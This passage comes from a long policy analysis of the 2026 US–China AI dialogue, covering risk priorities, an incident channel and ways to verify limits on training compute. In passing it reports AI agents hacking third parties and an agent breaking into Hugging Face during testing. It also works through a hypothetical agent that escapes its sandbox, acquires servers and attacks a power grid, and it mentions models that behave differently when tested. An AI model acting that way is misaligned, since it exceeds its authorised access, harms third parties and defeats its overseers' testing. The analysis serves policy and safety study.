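American proponents also disagree about what to discuss first. The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to concentrate on the risk of humans losing control of the most advanced models. It could point to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026 that internal models had hacked third parties. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies later signed an open letter warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it.

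Bessent's priority was still the one he had named in May, keeping such models from non-state actors (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). His job may explain some of this, since a Treasury secretary is responsible for the financial system, and a hacker with a powerful model threatens it more directly than a future superintelligence does. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* connects his interest in AI with fears for the systems that move money between American banks. The abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos added to the pressure in the spring.

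The two priorities would restrict different people. Keeping models away from criminals means guarding against theft, checking customers and blocking dangerous requests. Preventing loss of control may require the leading developers to slow down, which could shrink the United States' lead. On 8 September, Bessent rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". Cooperation against criminals avoids that problem, since it need not slow American companies.

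The difference is still one of emphasis. Bessent has talked publicly about runaway AI agents, and in November he said the dialogue should help keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Much like Li in Beijing, the Center for American Progress counts individuals gaining the ability to make weapons among the possible results of losing control of AI. It hopes Bessent's agenda is an indirect approach to the larger problem.

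Misuse by non-state actors is also the easiest risk to discuss with Chinese and European experts. Jiang, of Fudan University, attended side events of the Munich Security Conference in February 2026 and noticed how far American and European participants agreed. They were most worried about cyberattacks, terrorism, and nuclear, biological and chemical threats (*AI Side Events at the Munich Security Conference*, 2026). The same week, more than 20 Chinese and European experts held a meeting in Munich specifically on misuse by non-state actors (CISS, 2026). Graylin left Shanghai with similar advice for Americans. He expects proposals about loss of control to make little progress with Beijing, and proposals for a joint effort against cyber, biological and chemical misuse to do better.

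The US and China can agree more easily on terrorists, because they are a shared enemy. But if Xue is right that loss of control is the most concerning risk, talks that concentrate on terrorists would reach agreement by leaving out the more serious danger.

### Military accidents

Military accidents barely appear in these rankings, even though the best-known agreement between the two governments is about human control of nuclear weapons. Xi did not mention military AI in Shanghai, and Xue has no separate category for it. Fu comes closest with her remark about countries using AI against each other. Bessent said in November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", which could include a military one.

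Experts do discuss military accidents, even though the rankings omit them. CISS has hosted 14 rounds of a US–China dialogue on AI and international security, and Xiao Qian has warned that one country could mistake a malfunction for an attack. The rankings may omit military accidents because they list risks by cause, and such an accident can result from misuse, loss of control or human error.

In his glossary, Li suggests borrowing two tests that could matter after such an accident. International lawyers use them to decide whether a state controls an armed group. Under "effective control", as he describes it, the state must have ordered the particular act. Under "overall control", the state need only equip or support the group and help plan its military actions. If an autonomous drone fired on a ship without an order, the country that sent it might escape responsibility under "effective control"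 but would probably be responsible under "overall control". A government that wants to reassure its rival should prefer "overall control", because it could not then excuse itself by blaming the machine.

### What comparisons of documents have found

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by officials, senior academics and other influential people in both countries. The search for Chinese statements began with the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence and later included terms found along the way, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". In these statements, people in both countries feared systems that escape human control and an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly makes itself more intelligent. Under a 2024 Chinese standard, for example, companies should be cautious with any model that could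 deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. Unlike the US texts, the Chinese texts also dealt with AI content that breaks the Communist Party's limits on speech.

Wasil and Durgin, who call their method subjective, looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to security. Their review showed that influential people in China held these worries by 2024, but it cannot show how common the worries were or whether the same people would have put them first.

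Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, were more systematic. In April 2024 they gathered 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and papers that accompanied new models. They read them line by line in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or type of governance they discussed. Two of the researchers then judged separately how far the countries agreed on each topic, and settled any differences by discussion. For risks, the results were:

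| Agreement | Risks |
|---|---|
| Strong | Users get too little information about a system; systems are unreliable |
| Moderate | Systems fail in unusual conditions; bias; nobody can explain a model's output; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity |
| Weak | Loss of privacy |

The category "dangerous capabilities" matters most for the talks because it includes help with weapons, hacking, mass persuasion and the ability to evade human control. Siddiqui and colleagues found fairly strong agreement about chemical and biological weapons, but Chinese testers tended to treat them as a kind of forbidden content. One state-linked institute put hazardous chemicals in the same category as gambling and pornography. American officials were more interested in whether AI made building a weapon any easier than it already was with the internet. The researchers found some concern in China about models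 that copy themselves or evade oversight, and much more in the United States.

This last finding is probably out of date. Version 2.0 of China's framework, with its scenario of AI competing for control, appeared more than a year after Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) adds that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has since tested for frontier risks with methods closer to those used in the United States and Britain. The American documents are also out of date. Government departments and agencies supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from the Biden order that Trump later revoked.

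Agreement is also different from priority. Both countries want reliable AI, but no president needs to fly to Shenzhen to discuss it.

### Political content, jobs and exclusion

Sheehan and Singer find that China has written its binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, and secondarily to address privacy, discrimination and jobs. They expect that to continue, even though the framework now covers nearly thirty risks. Few proponents of US–China talks raise politically sensitive content as a risk to discuss.

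Concern about jobs has grown since then. For *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan asked roughly a dozen influential people in Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks over the coming decade. Jobs ranked sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026, when they were almost level with misinformation and far ahead of the other risks, including catastrophic risk. Sheehan warns that the exercise was very unscientific, but it is a useful check on Xue's ranking. The people who advise Chinese regulators and companies may worry less about loss of control than China's best-known scholars do.

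Several of Sheehan's contacts traced the change to Wuhan, where the technology company Baidu expanded its driverless taxi service in 2024. A local taxi company accused technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, and the complaint spread widely online. Sheehan also passes on a rumour that He Lifeng, who now leads the Chinese side in the AI talks, became worried about jobs and commissioned a study.

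Even so, jobs may never be a major subject of the talks. If a Chinese company replaces its staff with Chinese software, Beijing can respond without asking Washington. The same is true of political content. A government can therefore rank a risk first at home and still give it little priority in talks with a rival.

Exclusion from AI is different because it depends partly on what other countries will sell or share. Other governments besides China's also give it priority. Graylin reports that a UN meeting on AI governance in July 2026 received more than 1,500 submissions, and that most of the non-government groups put safety first, while governments prioritized helping countries build AI capacity. Most governments have no domestic frontier AI company, so they have more immediate reason to worry about access than about how such a company tests its models.

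### Does the memory of industrialization explain Chinese optimism?

Xue says that people in China are among the most positive in the world about AI, while Europeans and Americans are generally more negative. Polls support him. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 40% in Canada, 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. Ipsos polls online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the general population, so the true gap may be smaller.

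People can like AI in general and still fear losing their own jobs to it. Sheehan reports that this fear rose sharply in China in the two years to early 2026, among ordinary people as well as policy experts.

Xue attributes Western pessimism to painful memories of the earlier industrial revolutions. That doesn't easily explain why China would be less pessimistic, because it went through a painful upheaval much more recently, and many Chinese people remember it themselves. Sheehan notes that state-owned companies laid off 25 million workers between 1998 and 2001, and that China gained 600 million city dwellers between 1985 and 2020.

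Sheehan's own explanation seems better. China's economic output per person grew about 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, while America's doubled. Officials, and probably many ordinary people, learned that disruption was worth it as long as the economy kept growing. This also helps explain why the mood is changing, since the recovery after the pandemic never fully reached ordinary wage earners and young people struggled to find work. A memory of the nineteenth century could not explain such a change within two years.

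Some of the apparent optimism may also come from censorship. Wang (2026) argues in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, that the AI debate in China is quiet because of "control, not consent". If so, polls and newspapers could both understate public worry. Sheehan cites a state newspaper article with the headline that AI must be controllable and "technological anxiety must also be controllable". A government that tries to manage public anxiety about AI has already noticed it, so American negotiators should be careful about treating Chinese optimism as a sign that Beijing feels relaxed about the technology.

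## What should the talks deliver?

Chinese and American supporters of the talks would start with much the same work: a way for the two governments to warn each other about accidents, a common vocabulary and some exchange of testing methods. Help for poorer countries and relief from technology restrictions are mostly Chinese requests. The governments also want an agreement to show different things, so they describe the same meetings differently.

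Four plans from 2026 cover most of the proposals. Two are by scholars at Tsinghua's CISS: Xiao (2026), *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, and Sun (2026), *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*. The other two come from Brookings. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology there, sets out his plan by answering a colleague's questions in Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* MacCarthy and Schonander propose a narrower plan. They also describe a more ambitious proposal by the industry analyst Paul Triolo but reject it for now.

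| Outcome | Chinese proponent | American proponent |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Xiao: emergency contact points between agencies | Bessent: alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security |
| Shared terms | Sun: common tiers of risk | Chan: shared definitions of high-risk uses |
| Exchange of testing methods | Xiao: a joint technical working group | MacCarthy and Schonander: regular meetings of government experts |
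| Red lines | Sun: limits on AI in nuclear command | Triolo: limits covering cyber operations, biology and autonomous military escalation |
| Help for developing countries | Sun: joint pilot projects in health, farming and disaster warning | None in these plans |
| Relief from technology restrictions | Xiao: no new sanctions just before a meeting | None; MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chip controls off the agenda |

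### Xiao Qian's programme

Xiao borrows three categories from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence: misuse by non-state actors, malfunction and systemic risk. The two sides can use the word "malfunction" without first agreeing on what "loss of control" means, because it covers both a rogue AI agent and a false alarm from a radar system.

Xiao thinks preventing misuse offers the best chance of early cooperation, starting with cyberattacks and biology. The two governments could name types of critical infrastructure that deserve protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. They could also make their watermarking systems compatible, so that software in one country can recognise AI-generated content from the other. Xiao puts the negative lists under non-state actors, but criminals won't follow a voluntary list. The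 lists would matter mainly if the two governments' own hackers followed them, which would be a bigger commitment than Xiao's category suggests.

Xiao wants a joint working group on malfunction to compare testing methods, expectations for tests before release, and ways of classifying risks and reporting incidents. Scientists would also need places to meet, online or in third countries, without fearing that attending might make later travel harder.

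Systemic risk, which for Xiao includes risks to children, jobs and education, may be the least politically sensitive category and so the easiest one in which to show goodwill. Cooperation probably also matters least there, because each country can protect its own children and retrain its own workers. An agreement on children would give the two presidents something to announce, but it would be a poor use of the time of the few officials who understand frontier models.

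The most practical part of the programme concerns emergencies. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities know the most about frontier AI but only governments can make policy or manage a national crisis. Since both governments are still building their expertise, Xiao would begin with named contact points in the relevant agencies and develop a fuller crisis system later.

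Xiao also criticises Beijing, which has called for substantive technical talks without publishing a clear agenda. This leaves Washington to propose many of the topics. Xiao asks the Americans only to delay sanctions until after a meeting, a much smaller request than lifting them. Even so, the United States tightened restrictions on AI chips shortly before the Shenzhen summit, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance.

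### Sun Chenghao's plan to extend the nuclear statement

Sun wants to extend the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons to more countries and more weapons. It could cover other "strategic systems with high deterrence potential". He does not say which systems, and would let Track 2 experts work on the definition first.

He also wants to make the existing promise more detailed. Experts would divide a nuclear weapon system and a conflict scenario into steps and look for the risks that AI adds at each one. Suppose a satellite detects heat, software classifies it as a missile launch, officers assess the warning, a president decides and the military sends the order. The 2024 statement covers the president's decision but not the software that classified the heat, even though a false warning could lead the president to make a disastrous decision.

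Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, partly because AI might bring benefits there, so he looks for red lines that both countries could accept at particular steps in the command process. But a detailed map of these steps would reveal how each country would fight a nuclear war. Sun accepts that neither side will be very open about this soon, and he advises against rushing into substantive military talks. Experts could still study an invented command system that resembles neither country's.

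The plan would fill a gap. News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026) noted that no further details had followed in the year and a half since the nuclear statement.

Outside the military field, Sun proposes that the US and China use common tiers to classify risks and run joint projects through the UN, such as forecasting the spread of infectious diseases. He hopes the two countries might come to see each other as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. He insists he is not proposing a "G2", a world run by two powers.

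### Chan's guidelines and the technical exchange

Chan's first proposal is a set of non-binding guidelines for deploying frontier models. They would cover models' help with cyber, chemical and biological attacks, define high-risk uses and set minimum restrictions on dangerous behaviour. They are meant to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker looks for whichever country's model has the weakest safeguards.

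Chan also proposes that the governments share limited information about attempted misuse, such as people's prompts, behaviour and apparent aims. If a group tried and failed to get help with a toxin from a Chinese model, a description of the group's methods might help an American company recognise the group's next attempt. Misuse needs a careful definition, because Chinese regulators also count forbidden political speech as a harm, and an American company should not help them find a dissident.

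MacCarthy and Schonander would leave out even Chan's guidelines at first, because they do not want the talks to aim at "shared norms". They propose that each government explain how it tests for and reduces a few risks, so that the other could adopt whatever it found useful. The risks include cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable AI that could damage critical infrastructure, for example by writing defective code. Red lines and limits on releasing models might follow once the two sides trust each other more.

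Their approach is quicker to carry out, because officials can describe a test next month, while even a voluntary guideline would need approval from two governments and probably some consultation with companies. But a purely technical exchange leaves safety arbitrage in place if one side changes nothing in response.

Xiao's working group and the Brookings expert meetings would look almost identical to their participants. In October, according to China Daily, Sheehan suggested subjects that would suit either, such as how to test models that behave differently when they detect a test. James Andrew Lewis of CEPA, who has negotiated with China, told the same audience that arms control was the wrong framework for now, citing different perceptions of risk and a lack of the data that such negotiations need. He preferred standards, principles and guidelines. His position is closer to Chan's than to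 MacCarthy and Schonander's.

### How would an incident channel work?

In July, MacCarthy and Schonander thought Triolo's "crisis management mechanism" was too much to expect from the next phase of talks, though they thought the two governments might promise to call each other in an emergency. By late September, the governments had agreed to set up an incident channel, but they have not published a procedure for it.

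**What triggers a notice.** The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The earlier American proposal covered incidents that threaten national security. Xiao's list is longer:

- major AI safety incidents
- unexpected behaviour by frontier models
- significant cyber events involving AI
- large AI failures that affect critical infrastructure
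- newly found weaknesses in AI systems

Developers often see unexpected behaviour, so a channel that carried every case would soon fill with messages nobody read. Sheehan and Chan put more weight on incidents that cross borders, or might. The difference shows in the case of an OpenAI agent that got into Hugging Face's systems during testing. The incident fits Xiao's list, but a cross-border rule might require a notice only if the agent could also have reached computers in China. According to Xiao, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the agent, which suggests that a notice can bring help as well as reassurance.

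A company will usually notice the problem first and has to tell its government. An agency then has to check the report, and a contact point has to pass it to the other country, where someone must take it to a person with authority. The two governments' announcements do not name an office to send or receive these reports. The American process is weakest at the first step, because the United States has no general federal requirement for companies to report such incidents. In China, the weakest step may be passing the report on, since officials might hesitate to send bad news abroad.

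The two governments might communicate about a military incident over a different line. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If a drone malfunctioned, Beijing could receive one message from the Pentagon and another from the Treasury, so the two departments would have to agree on their account before contacting Beijing.

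**What a notice should contain.** A useful notice would include when the incident started, which systems it has reached, whether the AI is still running and how to stop it. It would also state whether any official ordered the action and give a number to call back. Instructions for stopping the AI may reveal a weakness in the sender's own systems, so governments will be tempted to leave them out. Chan recommends "selective sharing", beginning with limited information and incidents that are already public, which would at least let the two offices practise.

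Berkowitz reports that some people compare the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The line Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 actually carried typed messages, which gave translators time to work and left a record. Text would suit AI incidents too, because the details are technical and terms such as "loss of control" are used differently in Chinese and English.

A channel can also fail because one side does not want to answer, which better equipment would not fix. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs and Beijing declined.

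### A malfunction that looks like an attack

*AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (The Straits Times, September 2026) lists how to prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack as one of the open questions.

In a hypothetical case, an American company is testing an AI agent with strong hacking skills. The agent escapes its test environment, rents servers and breaks into a Chinese electricity company to get more computing power. Several substations shut down. Chinese investigators find a skilled intrusion coming from American addresses. Tensions over Taiwan are high that month, and the investigators think there is an 80% chance that the US government ordered the intrusion.

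Then a message arrives from Washington, saying the intrusion was an accident. How much this should change their minds depends on how often Washington would send such a message after a real accident, and how often it would send one to cover up an attack. Suppose it would send one after 90% of accidents and 30% of attacks. Of every 100 similar cases, 80 are attacks, of which 24 come with a false message, and 20 are accidents, of which 18 come with a true one. The message therefore lowers the chance of an attack from 80% to 57% (24 out of 42).

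The table repeats the calculation for two other channels. In one, the notice includes evidence that an attacker would rarely give away, such as a working method for shutting the agent down. In the other, Washington often fails to hear from the company in time.

| Type of channel | Notice sent after accidents | False notice sent after attacks | Chance of attack if a notice arrives | Chance of attack if none arrives |
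|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple message | 90% | 30% | 57% | 97% |
| Message with a way to stop the agent | 90% | 5% | 18% | 97% |
| Simple message, companies report late | 40% | 30% | 75% | 82% |

The numbers are invented for illustration. A bare assurance does not help much, because an attacker would say the same thing. A notice that helps the victim is much more convincing, so the channel may depend on governments sharing the information they most want to withhold.

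A good channel for reporting AI accidents also makes silence more suspicious. If Washington nearly always reports accidents, Beijing will reasonably treat an unreported one as an attack, which is dangerous if the company involved has not yet told Washington. If companies usually report late, Beijing will learn almost nothing from the channel, whether or not it receives a report. American reporting rules for companies would then matter more than anything the diplomats agree on.

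Both governments may be unsure at first what has happened, so a sensible procedure would let either one send a first message that admits uncertainty, such as "we think this may be ours and are checking", and follow it with updates. The two governments could also promise to ask before retaliating, although neither is likely to keep that promise while the damage is spreading.

### Why did the Geneva meeting disappoint?

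American accounts of the May 2024 meeting mostly blame the choice of delegates. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra, a special assistant at the White House, and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and that the discussion drifted into politics and trade. McGuire gives a similar account but takes China's choice of diplomats as a sign that Beijing was not serious.

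On the Chinese side, Sun and Zhang Xueyu's *AI: What Should Be Discussed?* (2024), published six months after the meeting, puts much of the blame on American policy. It argues that China became much less willing to cooperate because Washington wanted to discuss AI safety while continuing to restrict Chinese technology. It also names three operational problems: political disputes displaced technical questions, arguments about sanctions obscured the urgent shared risks, and the two sides expected different results.

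The two accounts largely agree that a discussion of AI risk turned into an argument about restrictions, but they disagree on why. If the problem was that the wrong people attended, China can solve it by sending engineers. But if the restrictions themselves were the problem, Chinese engineers would be told to bring them up too, or might not come at all.

Both explanations are probably partly right. China chose its own delegation, and American policy did not prevent it from sending technical experts. But officials from any country would find it hard not to mention restrictions on their industry when discussing a shared danger with the government that had just imposed them.

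The writers even describe the subject of the meeting differently. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, while Sun's later summary mentions the technology's risks and global governance. This fits Sun and Zhang's complaint about mismatched expectations. They suggest that Track 2 experts or junior officials meet first to settle the aims, so that the main meeting can work through specific scenarios. That would take little effort and could help whichever explanation is right.

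In 2026 both governments gave the talks to economic officials. Before the Beijing summit, China had suggested a dialogue led by Bessent and the vice finance minister Liao Min, Laurie Chen of Reuters reported. MacCarthy and Schonander had heard a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the party's top leadership committee. With He Lifeng opposite Bessent, the delegations match better than they did in Geneva, partly because neither leader is an AI specialist. That also makes the technical experts behind them even more important.

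### What the September accounts include

The White House published its account of Xi's state visit in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese list has eight items, with AI seventh, just before the loan of two pandas to Atlanta's zoo. The passages on AI compare as follows, with the American wording as quoted by Stan and ChinaTechNews:

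| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
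| Choice of term | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention of an agreement on the term |

Apart from the name and the date, the texts match almost word for word, so officials probably negotiated the wording together. The White House presented "super intelligence" as a term both leaders had accepted, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reported, so it is odd that Beijing then used "AI" throughout. Beijing either did not accept the term or accepted it only for American use.

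The choice of term matters a little for the incident channel. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, a definition that would exclude every ordinary AI accident. The White House means AI in general, but an official reading the text in ten years might not know that. The two offices should define the term in their procedures, and can then use whichever name they like.

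China also published its own account of the leaders' conversation, a foreign ministry readout that Stan (2026) quotes in *'Always under human control'*. In it, Xi says that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". He wants them to jointly prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. These last two aims were Xi's proposals. They do not appear in the Chinese list's item on AI, and the agreed text contains much less than he proposed.

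According to the same readout, Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on it. A few hours earlier, he had written online that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. He could have held both views, since countries can cooperate on AI without regulating it. But each government gave its own public a version of the talks that suited its leader, and by the next morning the White House had published no readout that might have settled the matter.

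### What the November accounts include

In October the US and China were racing to shape the AI agenda for Shenzhen, according to unnamed sources cited by The Star. Chan hoped for a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about cross-border incidents, and thought both were feasible.

Public accounts of the summit emphasised broader principles. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Xi's remarks include one sentence on AI. In Xinhua's Russian version, it calls on the two countries to step up contacts and coordination, prevent AI risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. It does not mention weapons, the dialogue or the incident channel.

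The White House titled its summary *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America's Security* (2026). The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions comes from Bessent's television interview, which AsiaOne reported. Xinhua reports only Xi's general call for human control. BigGo Finance reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

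| | American accounts | Chinese accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Humans take part in all military decisions that use AI (Bessent) | AI always stays under human control (Xi) |
| Status | An agreement between the leaders | A call by Xi |
| Wider purpose | "Minimum guardrails" (reported after Trump's remarks) | Part of a relationship of strategic stability |

Perhaps Xi repeated China's standard phrase about human control, Trump agreed, and Bessent described this as a promise about military decisions. The leaders may instead have made a specific promise that neither wanted to put in writing. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

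The promise of human involvement would need a lot of explanation. Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly. The promise changes very little if switching on the gun counts as human involvement, and neither navy will keep it if a person must approve every shot. Sun's method of dividing a decision into steps would help, but the commitment seems to have come before the analysis.

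### What would an agreement prove?

The two sides differ over some outcomes. Sun wants joint projects for developing countries, and the American plans do not include any. Chinese officials want fewer technology restrictions, which Washington treats as a separate subject. On the incident channel, shared terms and testing methods, however, the differences within each country are about as large as those between them. Chan and Xiao could probably agree quickly on a short text covering all three.

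Two Chinese articles treat the dialogue as already an achievement, because it shows two major powers managing a global problem together and as equals. In June, the People's Daily commentary *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026) presented joint work on AI as "a concrete step toward implementing the consensus" between the presidents. After the September visit, China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) called the dialogue a way for great powers to set an example in global AI governance, and a new support for stable relations.

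The White House wants to avoid giving that impression. Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, supported the dialogue in September but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Even Chan, who is friendlier to cooperation, wants the United States to use the talks to reassert its leadership and keep China from defining the terms. He expects Xi to use the talks to show the world that the two countries are working together.

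Each side also sees the other's interest in talks as a sign of weakness. Bessent attributes the talks to the American lead in AI. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators claimed in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

The two sides seem to disagree more about what the results of the talks should prove than about what the talks should produce, at least for the first year or so. They would disagree more about the results themselves if China made further progress conditional on help for poorer countries or relief from chip controls, but it has not done so publicly.

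Symbolism has some practical value. Chan points out that many Chinese participants could not discuss much with Americans without the "green light from the top" that an official dialogue gives them. But a government that values talks as a symbol of good relations may suspend them when relations are bad. China did this in August 2022, when it cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Neither government would lose prestige by promising in writing to keep the incident channel open when other talks stop, but none of the four plans includes such a promise.

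## Must each side be able to check the other?

Some promises about AI are worth making even if nobody can check them. The United States and China lose almost nothing by agreeing on definitions or warning each other about accidents. But a country that keeps to a limit on training could fall behind if its rival secretly ignores the limit. Researchers have worked out ways to check such a limit, though the most revealing ones need a few more years of development. China accepts inspection in some other fields, but it has firm views about who should inspect whom and when.

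### When a secret breach hurts the honest side

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, says countries might refuse to regulate their companies unless they can see their rivals behaving similarly. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), the group's main study, compares the problem to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat.

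Suppose that countries A and B agree to stop training models above a certain size, and that the outcomes have these invented values:

| | B keeps the limit | B secretly breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3 for each | 0 for A, 4 for B |
| A secretly breaks it | 4 for A, 0 for B | 1 for each |

Both countries would rather get 3 than 1, but each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Suppose A has a probability *p* of discovering B's cheating early enough to resume its own training, which would leave both countries with 1. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*, to B. That is less than 3 if *p* is above one third, so checks can deter cheating even if they would miss it almost two thirds of the time.

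But the more a secret lead is worth, the higher the chance of detection has to be. If the lead were worth 10 instead of 4, A would need to catch B more than 78% of the time. So people who expect advanced AI to decide the contest between the two countries need much better checks than people who expect it to be one more useful technology.

Many promises don't have this structure. A simple test is whether a country would regret keeping its promise if it learned that the other had broken its own.

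| Measure | What the honest side loses if the other cheats | Need for checks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | Almost nothing | None |
| Notices of AI incidents | A warning it had hoped to receive | None to begin with |
| Publishing research on how to control AI | Usually little | None |
| Testing models before release | Some time | Useful |
| A cap on training, or a pause | Possibly its lead | Essential |

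The Center for American Progress thinks the United States might gain from publishing its research on controlling AI even if China published nothing in return. Chinese developers could use the research to make their open-weight models safer, and people all over the world run those models. None of the five results the think tank suggested for the September talks would need inspectors, but the slower pace of development it hopes for later would need them.

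Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" could also work without verification, since neither country's steps depend on the other's. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of historical case studies, finds that some security agreements created institutions to monitor them while others relied on voluntary compliance.

Harack and colleagues also assess which agreements countries could check. States could already verify the pooling of resources for a shared project. They could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Verification is weakest for rules on AI-enabled weapons. It is "very limited" today and would still be limited after five years, because the devices move around and armed forces will not let a rival examine them. The leaders' November understanding about humans and military AI, as Bessent described it, is therefore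 among the hardest promises to check.

### How much computing does a frontier model take?

Most proposals for checking a limit on AI begin with computing power, because chips are physical objects and so are harder to copy or hide than data and algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the amount of computing in a model's main training as a stand-in for a better rule, such as requiring an international body to approve a developer's evidence that the model is safe. The science of AI safety isn't mature enough for that kind of rule.

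A common threshold is 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), which appeared in Biden's revoked executive order and is now in California's SB 53. The following calculation shows what it means in practice:

1. A chip that can do 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40% of that during training, does 4 × 10^14 a second.
2. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the chip does about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day.
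3. Dividing 10^26 by that figure gives about 2.9 million chip-days.
4. A developer could therefore finish in 100 days with about 29,000 chips.

A project of this size is hard to hide completely. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the run needs about 40 megawatts for more than three months. Someone also has to buy and connect the chips, and hire people to keep them running.

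The number of chips needed will fall, however, as the technology improves:

| Change | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|
| None | 29,000 |
| Chips five times as fast | 5,800 |
| A training method that needs a quarter of the operations | 7,200 |
| Both | 1,450 |

The same threshold would also allow stronger models as methods improve, because better methods produce a stronger model from the same amount of computing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, conclude that no agreement is likely to hold back a given level of ability forever. They see verification as a way to watch the newest and largest systems, so that governments can prepare defences before the same abilities spread.

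A count of training operations also misses some of what makes a model capable. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, accounted for 90–99% of training computing when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely much more on later training in reasoning, on data that other models generate, and on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Many rules don't count this work. The count also doesn't measure what people do with a finished model, which a thief can copy with hardly any computing.

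### Five ways to check

The main methods differ in what inspectors would look at:

| Method | What inspectors observe | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Sales records and the chips themselves | How much computing power someone has | Simple in principle, but needs access to suppliers |
| Monitoring data centres | Buildings, heat and electricity use | That a large site exists | Possible now from outside |
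| Confirming a training run | Records from chips, network cables and power meters | Whether the developer did what it declared | Probably a few years away |
| Testing models | A model's answers | What that model can do | In use, but hard to do confidentially between rivals |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Breaches of almost any kind | Could start soon |

A chip count would probably start with a register in which each owner of a large cluster declares its chips. Inspectors could then visit a sample of sites to check that the chips are still there. The obvious way to evade this is to smuggle chips or make them without declaring them. China makes AI chips of its own, so inspectors would need some access to Chinese factories as well as American sales records. Harack and colleagues note that the best gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so an agreement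 might have to cover those too or limit what they can do.

Governments can monitor data centres without permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a 2024 review, lists satellite images, heat and unusual patterns of power use among the signs that might reveal an unauthorized site. These signs show much less about what a known site is doing. In a data centre with 300,000 chips, the run in the example would use less than a tenth of the capacity, and the building would look the same from above. A developer could also split the work among several smaller sites. Harack and colleagues assume such splitting will become easy and design their proposals to work anyway.

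**Confirming a training run** is the most ambitious method. The developer would have to prove what its chips did without handing over the model, its code or its training data. Harack and colleagues describe a system that would work roughly like this:

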